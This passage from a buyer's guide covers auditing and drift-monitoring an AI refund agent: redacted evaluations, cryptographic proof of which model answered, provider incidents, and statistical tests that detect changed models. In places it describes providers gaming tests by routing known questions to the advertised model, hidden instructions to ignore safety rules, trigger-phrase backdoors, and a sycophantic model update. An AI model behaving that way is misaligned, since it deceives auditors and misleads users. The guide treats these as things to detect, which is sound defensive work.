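METR had much better access for two documents it published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence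 it could and couldn't discuss.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. A buyer should ask what terms an evaluator worked under, because a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

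A vendor may have good reasons to hide parts of an audit of a refund agent, such as the exact wording of an attack that still works. The buyer can accept this and ask the auditor to state whether the vendor removed anything and whether any conclusion depends on the removed material. The buyer can also ask how the report changed before publication. For a review in May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions, with an appendix on the differences.

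Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, where measurement methods are unsettled and companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly verify. A claim about a $100 refund limit is far easier to verify, so a refund vendor has less excuse for asking buyers to trust its judgement.

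### Proving which model took the test

Even with complete transcripts, a buyer may not know which model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the advertised model, and all other questions to a cheaper one. Private test cases make this harder, and statistical tests can sometimes detect a substitute model from its answers.

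Cryptography offers stronger evidence. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with academic and industry partners. To use it, the supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. After the model replies to a prompt, the supplier generates a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

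Generating the proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics processor time as running the model on an ordinary system, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), the proof is almost 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. If each of the 1,260 test conversations were a single request of that length, one processor could generate all the proofs in just over three hours, and the buyer could check them in about six. That is practical for an audit, and much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

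The retailer can't use FlashProve yet. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, about 770 English words, and the agent's instructions and returns policy alone would probably exceed that. The prototype also requires a special version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and makes no random choices. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's top choice of token at every position. Anthropic has not announced plans to add the system to its commercial services.

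If suppliers do adopt it, they won't have to prove every reply. After the month's conversations have ended, the retailer could pick 60 at random and demand proofs for those. If a substitute model had answered 5 percent of customers, the retailer would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. This would also work against a provider that uses the genuine model only for tests.

Some processors could do a similar job using a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which protects a program from the machine's owner. The chip records a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a built-in key, and an outsider can check the signature. An auditor could load the model, the secret test questions and the grading program into this area, and the signed record would link the score to all three. Cai and colleagues note that this approach slows a model less than cryptographic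 proofs do, but depends on particular hardware and on providers' willingness to use it. The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Neither method can show that the test was good. An auditor could ask the refund agent for the shop's opening hours 900 times, and every proof would be valid even though none of the questions tested refunds. A signed score from a grading program that misses half the failures would also be valid. The proof also covers only certain software, which may not include the policy pages or the payment system.

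### Which claims a buyer can check

The last column of this table applies to a commissioning buyer that has the transcripts and a copy of the agent, and to a relying buyer that has only the report. A relying buyer can check several more of the claims if the vendor gives it transcripts or a trial account, so it should ask for both before signing.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
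| "Our agent holds a current certificate" | An entry in the issuer's register with the same product and dates | Either buyer |
| "Our certifier is accredited" | An entry in the accreditation body's register for that exact standard | Either buyer |
| "The agent passed 900 tests" | Dated transcripts, tool records and the grading rules | Commissioning buyer |
| "The agent can't refund more than $100" | Payment settings and a log of rejected attempts | Commissioning buyer |
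| "We repaired every failure" | Reruns of the failed cases and results on new ones | Commissioning buyer |
| "Our auditor finds most serious defects" | Results with planted defects | Commissioning buyer |
| "The audited model is the one that answers customers" | Cryptographic or hardware-backed proofs for both test and live replies | Neither, until suppliers provide them |
| "4 percent of support agents make unauthorised tool calls" | The number of agents, how the seller chose them and what it counted | Neither, until the seller publishes its method |
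| "Certified agents cause fewer losses" | Claims data for certified agents and similar uncertified ones | Neither, until insurers publish the data |
| "Our agent is safe" | None would be enough, because the claim names no failure, rate or conditions | Neither |

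## Buying drift monitoring: what a subscription measures

An audit covers only the days of the test, even if every re-check confirms its results. Companies buy monitoring to find out when the agent's behaviour changes after that. But sellers use the word "drift" for several problems, and a service that detects one can miss the others.

### What can cause drift

Five kinds of change could make the refund agent behave differently:

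- **Provider-side changes.** The supplier alters the model or the way it runs it. The agent might start to accept weaker excuses for late returns, although the retailer has touched nothing.
- **The deployer's own edits.** Someone adds "keep replies short" to the instructions, and the agent stops mentioning the deadline.
- **Changed documents or tools.** An editor mistypes the returns window as 60 days, or the payment system slows down and the agent pays twice.
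- **Changed customers.** After Christmas, more people return gifts without an order number.
- **New attacks.** Customers share a message that gets late refunds approved.

A change in customers or new attacks can raise the failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed, because more of its conversations are of a kind it handles badly.

Some sellers use "drift" even more broadly. Kriv AI's *Model Drift & Continuous Evaluation Pipeline for Amazon Bedrock* offers to monitor seven "drift vectors", including rising costs and a comparison of three Claude models. Both may be useful, but neither measures whether the retailer's refunds are correct.

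### Provider-side changes on record

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 without announcing it, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. No pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI started to restore the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

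That account concerns ChatGPT, but a refund agent would normally reach its model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected API customers. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options.

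Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The rate of misrouting depended on where a customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. At one request per conversation, the initial 0.8 percent would have affected 800 of the refund agent's conversations a month, while the rate on Vertex AI would have affected fewer than one.

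Later incidents came with much less explanation. In May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users", and announced a full recovery about 32 hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). On 14 August GPT-5.6 Terra began returning some incomplete, malformed or unexpected replies, including through the API. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) puts the duration at about 10.5 hours, long enough for the refund agent to handle some 1,500 conversations. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected API services but no symptoms, so a retailer couldn't have told from it whether to expect slow replies or wrong refunds.

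Some changes may come without notice. In *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged mistakenly moving about 3 percent of Pro and Thinking turns to the smaller GPT-5.5-mini in August. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff said that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models, but did not describe the checks. The first report is second-hand and both threads concern ChatGPT subscriptions, so they are weak evidence about agents that use the API.

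The retailer's scope statement names a dated model version, which prevents some unexpected changes. But TianPan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, an engineer's blog post, points out that the date fixes only the model's weights, so the supplier can still change its safety filters and the software around the model. The post includes no measurements, though Anthropic's three bugs support the argument because they changed the answers without changing the weights.

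An announced change can also affect only some of the ways customers reach a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex on 14 October 2026 but kept it available through the API, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. A retailer whose agent used GPT-5.5 through the API could therefore no longer test the model by asking it questions in ChatGPT.

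A deployer can cause similar trouble with one line of text, as Anthropic did with its own programming agent in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API. One was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final replies under 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls under 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

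### Replaying a fixed prompt set

A drift monitoring service sends the agent a fixed set of test prompts and stores the first answers as a baseline. It then resends the prompts on a schedule, scores how much the new answers differ from the baseline, and sends an alert if a score is too high.

*We Built a Service That Catches LLM Drift Before Your Users Do* describes DriftWatch, a monitoring service that Cole offers. It costs £99 a month to test 100 prompts every hour, or £249 a month to test unlimited prompts every 15 minutes. Customers can also run a free version themselves. The service checks whether an answer still has the required format, whether its length has changed and how similar its meaning is to the baseline. It combines the results into a score from 0 (no drift) to 1 (completely different behaviour).

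The cheaper plan produces about 72,000 answers a month, all to the same 100 questions, so it can't reveal a failure that none of those questions triggers.

DriftWatch sends prompts to the customer's "LLM endpoint", the address software uses to call the model. The retailer should ask whether the service can instead call the complete agent, including its instructions, documents and a test copy of the refund tool. A monitor that calls only the model would not detect a wrong deadline on the returns page.

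The prompts should also include some long conversations. Another fault in Claude Code made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, but only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A monitor that starts a new conversation for every prompt could never trigger that fault. The retailer could include a customer who asks about a kettle, leaves for two hours and comes back with the order number.

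To detect changes to a supplier's safety filters, TianPan.co recommends running the same fifty to a few hundred borderline prompts every day. Some should be legitimate requests that a stricter filter might block, such as a complaint that a kettle gave someone an electric shock. Others should be requests that the agent must refuse, to check whether the filter has become too lenient. The post argues that any change in the results must come from the provider, because the prompts never change. This is true only if the retailer's instructions, documents and tools have also stayed the same and the change is larger than the normal variation between runs.

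### Why similar wording is a poor measure

Cole's sample output shows how sensitive a drift score can be to harmless changes. In two consecutive runs on the same model, an answer changed from "neutral" to "Neutral" and scored 0.575. A change in the spacing of some data scored 0.316. A capital letter doesn't matter in a message to a customer, but it can matter if another program reads the answer. Payment software, for example, might accept "approve" and reject "Approve".

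Cole later reported that GPT-5.2 Instant had silently changed, with scores from 0.316 to 0.575 on the affected types of prompt. One model had already received both the lowest and highest of those scores in consecutive runs, so they are poor evidence of an update. The reported symptom, extra text before data that a program had to read, is more convincing.

A comparison of wording can also miss the most expensive errors. Suppose the baseline reply is "We have refunded $40 to your card", and the correct amount is still $40:

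| New reply | Baseline words still present | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Your $40 refund is on its way" | 2 of 7 | Yes |
| "We have refunded $400 to your card" | 6 of 7 | No |

An alarm sensitive enough to catch the second reply would also go off for almost any rephrasing. Scores based on meaning instead of words are usually less affected by rephrasing, but two sentences about a card refund may still score as nearly identical. The retailer needs a rule that compares the amount in the refund tool's record with the amount on the order.

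### Grading a sample of live traffic

Live grading covers customers' actual requests, including ones that nobody thought of when writing the test prompts. Software records each conversation as a trace, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. Rules or a judge model then assess a sample, and the service compares the failure rate with that of earlier weeks. People read some of the flagged conversations and turn new kinds of failure into test cases.

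*Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes this work at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog continuously checks its own agents for invented facts, failures to answer and prompt injection, and adds unusual traces to its test data. Traces also help explain false alarms. During testing, Datadog's safety filter, AI Guard, flagged a harmless request for math help. The trace showed that the filter had mistaken Python code in the model's explanation for an attack, and engineers fixed this without making it miss more real attacks.

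Tool records can reveal a change that is hard to see in any single answer. During the Claude Code complaints, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms in the two match closely. A retailer could similarly track how often its agent looks up an order before paying a refund.

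The judge model's errors can hide much of a change in the failure rate. A judge that catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers would flag about 28 of 1,000 conversations at a failure rate of 1 percent, and about 36 at 2 percent. Doubling the failure rate would therefore raise the number of flags by just over a quarter.

The judge can drift too, because it is usually also a supplier's model. If the supplier changes the model in a way that makes it grade more strictly, the dashboard will show a decline in an agent that hasn't changed. To detect this, the service can have the judge regrade the same 200 old conversations every week. Any lasting change in those grades must come from the judge or its instructions.

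Prices for live monitoring are hard to compare. BeaconShield Labs bundles monitoring with attacks and audits in one retainer. Kriv AI lists competing monitoring software at $15,000 to $300,000 a year, but it has an interest in making its competitors look expensive.

### Comparing distributions

A distribution is the share of cases that fall into each of several groups, such as the share of messages about deliveries, returns and payments. The service saves the shares from a reference period, calculates new ones each day or week, and sends an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold. The comparison needs no judge model, so it uses little compute and can run on every conversation.

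A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If b is a group's share in the reference period and a is its share now, the index is the sum over all groups of

(a − b) × ln(a / b)

Identical distributions give 0. Analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above about 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose the refund agent's failures double from 1 to 2 percent of its answers. There are two groups, failures and good answers:

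- Failures: (0.02 − 0.01) × ln(0.02 / 0.01) = 0.0069
- Good answers: (0.98 − 0.99) × ln(0.98 / 0.99) = 0.0001

The index is about 0.007, far below the usual warning level of 0.1, although the retailer now has 2,000 failures a month instead of 1,000. The failure rate would have to exceed 6 percent before the index reached 0.1.

The same index reacts strongly to harmless changes in the size of common groups. If questions about deliveries rise from 30 to 50 percent of conversations in December, the index reaches 0.17, even if the agent answers them all perfectly.

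The index can be much more useful when it is calculated for a chosen group of conversations. Suppose 5 percent of customers ask for a refund after the deadline and the agent wrongly grants 20 percent of these requests, so the error occurs in 1 percent of all conversations. If the agent starts to grant 40 percent, the index for all conversations is only 0.007, but the index for late requests alone is about 0.20, which sets off the alarm. The retailer has to choose such groups itself, because a seller doesn't know which refunds are risky.

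Kriv AI applies this index and three similar measures to customers' prompts, retrieved documents and the values the agent sends to its tools. These measures can't distinguish correct refunds from wrong ones unless someone grades the conversations first. The company sets the thresholds with the customer in the first week, so a buyer should ask then what increase in wrong refunds would trigger an alert.

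Monitoring that measures only success can also miss a change. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent over five evaluation periods while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. Comparing output distributions might have caught this. For a refund agent, less variety may be harmless, or it may mean the agent has started to give every customer the same reply.

### Repeating attacks

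The remaining method is to attack the agent again at intervals and compare the results. Alice, a company that sells AI security testing, offers automated attacks on live systems through its WonderCheck service, on a schedule or on demand. The service looks for new weaknesses and old ones that have returned. It also tests whether filters block harmless messages or let harmful ones through. Alice does not publish a price. BeaconShield Labs attacks every month, more often than AIUC-1's quarterly retests.

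Both companies update their attacks, which makes their results harder to interpret. If 2 of 50 attacks worked in October and 6 of 50 in November, the agent may have become weaker or the attacks may have improved. The retailer should ask the tester to repeat the October attacks and report their results separately from those of the new ones. If the old attacks still work only twice, the agent probably hasn't changed, but customers may soon discover the new attacks.

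As in an audit, attacks say little about the mistakes the agent makes with honest customers, so they can't replace the other three methods.

### What an alert should contain

"Drift score 0.575" doesn't tell the person on duty whether to stop the refunds. A useful alert contains:

1. The failure, in words that a member of staff can understand.
2. The number of failures and the number of conversations checked, both now and in the reference period.
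3. How often chance alone would produce such a difference.
4. When the change started, and which languages, products or groups of customers it affects.
5. The versions of the model, instructions, documents, tools and filters, and any that changed shortly before.
6. A few complete conversations with their tool records, next to comparable ones from before the change.
7. The money lost so far and the customers who may need a correction.
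8. The person who has to act, and the first thing to do.

For the refund agent, an alert could read: "From 09:00 to 17:00 on 3 December, the agent paid 24 refunds after the 30-day deadline in 1,200 conversations, a rate of 2 percent, up from 1 percent in November. If the rate were still 1 percent, chance would produce this many late refunds less than one time in 500. The 24 refunds total $1,080. The model version, instructions and filters are unchanged, but someone edited the returns page at 08:40. Five conversations are attached. The duty manager should switch the agent to staff approval and check the page."

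A simple rule can produce this alert from payment records alone by comparing each refund's date with the order's deadline. It needs no judge model and can check every payment, so the retailer should set it up before paying for anything more elaborate. The threshold and the number of conversations determine how small a change such a monitor can detect and how often it raises a false alarm.

### What the subscription leaves to the buyer

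Most of these services end with a message to the buyer:

| Service | Frequency | Price | After an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole's DriftWatch | Hourly, or every 15 minutes | £99 or £249 a month | The buyer diagnoses and repairs |
| BeaconShield Labs | Continuous monitoring, monthly attacks | $5,000 a month | Staff help to assess the incident and suggest repairs |
| Kriv AI | Set up once, then run by the buyer | $45,000 to $110,000, plus usage | The buyer diagnoses and repairs |
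| Alice | Scheduled or on demand | Not published | The buyer receives findings ranked by severity |

Kriv AI states the limits of its service unusually clearly. It builds the monitoring system in four to six weeks and doesn't operate it afterwards unless the customer buys a separate retainer. It leaves repairs to the customer and doesn't guarantee that the system will detect all drift. The $45,000 version doesn't monitor retrieved documents or tool use, where many of the refund agent's costly errors would show up. Monitoring that covers them starts at $75,000.

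BeaconShield Labs offers more help, but its 24-hour response time applies only to business days. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody responds until Monday evening, the refund agent will have handled about 10,000 more conversations. The retailer therefore needs someone of its own who can switch off the refund tool at the weekend.

To diagnose the cause, the retailer can send the fixed prompts both to the complete agent and directly to the model, without its own instructions and documents. It then compares the answers with the baseline for each:

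| Result | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the agent both changed | Provider-side change | Report it and switch to another tested model |
| Only the agent changed | An edit, a document or a tool | Restore the previous version |
| Neither changed, but live failures rose across many customers | Different requests | Add the new requests to the tests and adjust the instructions |
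| Neither changed, but a few accounts or near-identical messages cause the failures | A new attack | Block the accounts and lower the refund limit |

This comparison can mislead if the prompts don't cover the affected requests or if several causes overlap. Anthropic's three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made them look like random variation.

Restoring an earlier version is simple only for the parts that the retailer controls. It can put back last week's instructions or returns page in minutes if it kept a copy. It can't restore a supplier's old filters or repair the supplier's servers, and switching hurriedly to an untested model could introduce new failures. The retailer should audit a second model in advance, or plan for staff to approve every refund until the supplier fixes the problem.

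## Testing whether a monitor would notice a change

Six months without an alert could mean that the refund agent hasn't changed, or that the monitor can't detect the changes that matter. Before signing, a buyer can estimate which is more likely from how many conversations the monitor grades, how small a change it has to detect, and how many false alarms the staff can tolerate.

### How many conversations the monitor has to grade

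Detection power is the probability that a monitor raises an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. Suppose a monitor compares the failure rate before a possible change, p, with the rate afterwards, q. To have 80 percent power and a false alarm rate of 5 percent per comparison, it has to grade about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

conversations in each period. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.842 from the 80 percent. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

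A monitor that reads 1 percent of the refund agent's traffic grades 1,000 conversations a month, so small changes take a very long time to detect:

| Change in failure rate | Graded conversations in each period | Time after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 8 days |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 34 days |
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 | 70 days |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | More than 13 years |

In the 34 days it takes to detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the agent would make about 2,300 more mistakes than usual, and the monitor would still have a one in five chance of missing the change. If the retailer knows the old rate precisely from a long record, about 480 new conversations are enough. If the judge model catches only 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers, the number of conversations needed rises from 1,140 to about 2,670.

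Sampling works even less well for rare failures. If the agent reveals a customer's address ten times a month, a monitor that reads 1 percent of traffic has about a 10 percent chance of reading at least one of those conversations. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to read 26 percent of traffic.

The retailer can often detect a change with fewer graded conversations by choosing which ones to grade. If late requests are 5 percent of conversations and the agent starts wrongly granting 40 percent of them instead of 20 percent, detecting the change takes 2,320 graded conversations when the retailer samples from all traffic. It takes about 80 when the retailer samples only late requests, and the agent receives that many late requests in half a day. Targeted grading only helps with weaknesses the retailer already knows about, so the retailer should still grade some conversations at random.

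### False alarms and repeated looks

A monitor that tests 100 prompts every hour makes 2,400 comparisons a day. If each has a 1 percent false alarm rate, the retailer will get about 24 false alarms a day, and its staff will soon stop reading them.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5 percent, each comparison can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.002 percent. This limit makes real changes harder to detect, so catching a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about 3,770 graded conversations in each period instead of 1,140.

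Combining the 100 prompts into a single hourly test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate reduces false alarms to about one every four days. Ignoring an alarm unless the same prompt also fails an hour later has the same effect, if chance variation in one hour is unrelated to variation in the next. A busy afternoon on the supplier's servers could make them related.

Testing even a single dashboard number often enough will cause false alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and staff who check every morning haven't fixed one. If they run an independent test each day with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they have a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common version of this practice, rerunning a test on the most recent grades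 whenever a new one arrived. It raised false alarms on 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

A sequential test lets staff check the result as often as they like. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. For the refund agent, someone could start with $1 and bet on each graded conversation that the failure rate has risen from 1 to 2 percent:

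- A failure doubles the money, because failures are twice as likely at 2 percent.
- A good answer multiplies the money by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1 percent.

If the failure rate is still 1 percent, the bet is fair and the average outcome stays at $1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at $20. On average, the alarm takes about 850 graded conversations if the rate has risen to 2 percent, and about 190 if it has risen to 4 percent.

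But the bet loses money while the agent is working normally. After 1,000 conversations at the old rate, typically only about 4 cents remain, and if the agent then changes, the bet has to win back that loss before the alarm goes off. A method from the 1950s called CUSUM in effect tops the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. A monitor that does this will eventually raise a false alarm, so the buyer should ask how long it runs between false alarms on average. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

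The choice of test can greatly affect whether a monitor detects a change. Li replaced a judge model with another version that graded slightly more leniently. A betting test detected the change in all 60 runs, while a test related to CUSUM, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected it only 8 percent of the time.

Li mainly wanted to find out whether the product or the judge had changed, so the judge regraded a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the product alarm also went off, but the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to regrade the fixed set often enough for a change in its grading to show up before the product alarm misleads anyone. If both alarms go off close together, the method always attributes them to the judge, so it could miss a real decline in the agent at the same time.

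### Tests that detect a changed model

Researchers have developed several ways to tell from outside whether a supplier has changed a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the supplier's API and one from a trusted reference, which can be the published model or the same API at an earlier date. The test measures how often answers match position by position, then calculates whether chance could explain the difference between the sets. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77 percent against altered models, some of which were quantised, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save money.

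In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

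*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester compares that answer with 100 answers from a genuine copy of the model run on their own computer, ranking them all by a score based on how predictable each word is under the genuine model. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, so its ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A cluster suggests a different model.

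The test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a change. Averaged as the share of substituted answers rose from none to all, it was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for heavily quantised models. The test can't check GPT or Claude, because nobody outside the supplier has a copy to run.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. Their test could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues'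 test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a very high threshold for an alarm, so they may have missed smaller changes. Their method compares neighbouring periods, so it could also miss a change made gradually over several weeks.

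*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the text a model returns, because only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, returned token probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can make one token much more likely than the other, so a prompt that used to produce both starts to produce only one.

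The researchers send very short prompts three times each at the setting with the least randomness and keep those that produce different answers. They then monitor the model by sending five of these prompts three times each. Checking hourly costs about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best text-only alternative at similar accuracy. They found at least one usable prompt on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size.

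The newest test prompts a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so the pattern of choices identifies them. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five questions and 50 answers to each. For the four models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The retailer could run it every day for less than $20 a year.

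### Subtle and partial substitution

These tests work best when a supplier replaces the whole model for every request. Cai and colleagues tried harder cases and concluded that tests of text alone are unreliable against a supplier that is trying to avoid detection. The classifiers they trained to distinguish original models' answers from those of quantised versions were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. When only 20 percent of the answers came from a quantised model, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, the same as when nothing has changed.

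Scores on standard exams barely changed either. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantised version scored 77.8 percent. When models were asked what they were, their answers identified the model family but not reliably the size or whether the model was quantised.

Later methods detect smaller changes, but partial substitution is still hard to detect. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of answers came from another model, but so far only in simulations that resampled stored answers. When Anthropic's routing error sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a test with 250 requests would have reached those servers about twice on average, and two unusual answers would look like ordinary variation.

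A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test, since a single letter sent every hour is easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues use questions from real users partly to prevent this, but they haven't tested whether it works. Cryptographic or hardware proofs would be stronger evidence, but they need the supplier's cooperation. Most retailers probably face accidental or unannounced changes more often than deliberate fraud, and the cheap tests are well suited to detecting such changes.

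### A changed model and a less safe agent

A test that detects a changed model doesn't show whether the refund agent has become less safe. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face in every trial, apparently because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test raised an alarm only 21 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues' test raised an alarm every time they gave GPT-6 Sol a neutral persona or a long, irrelevant introduction, although the model hadn't changed.

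The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming tasks and found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

The opposite error is more dangerous for the retailer. A test that sends prompts directly to the model can't detect a wrong deadline on the returns page.

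Richter and colleagues' betting test can instead compare scores for a particular behaviour. They trained three models further to remove their safety training, then compared how toxic the answers were before and after. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 answers. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. The user can also set a tolerance so the test ignores changes too small to matter. A retailer could score whether the agent grants refunds that the policy forbids, and tolerate a small rise in such refunds.

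The researchers warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret phrase. The test also depends on an accurate score.

The retailer can combine both kinds of test by using a cheap hourly check of the model to trigger a retest of the complete agent, while a separate monitor checks the refunds. If suspected changes were as frequent as on the 189 endpoints, this would add about one retest every 14 months. If the model check raised false alarms every week, the retests would cost too much, even if the check itself cost almost nothing.

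### An acceptance test for a monitor

The most direct way to test what a monitor can detect is to change something and wait for the alert. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026) did this with their own product, Stability Monitor. It compares 800 short answers at a time with an earlier set. While it ran every hour, they changed the model's family, version, serving software, precision or temperature (a setting that controls randomness). The monitor detected every change at the next check except a small reduction in temperature, which took 18 checks.

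The retailer can do the same with a copy of the refund agent that can't pay real money. It should make at least these four changes, one at a time:

| Change to the copy | Sign of the change | Monitor likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model for a cheaper one | Different answers to fixed prompts | One that checks only payments |
| Change "never refund after the deadline" to "avoid refunding after the deadline" | More late refunds | One that has no late requests in its prompts |
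| Remove the page about gift-card returns | Wrong answers about gift cards | One that calls the model without the documents |
| Raise the refund limit from $100 to $500 | Refunds above $100 | One that compares only wording |

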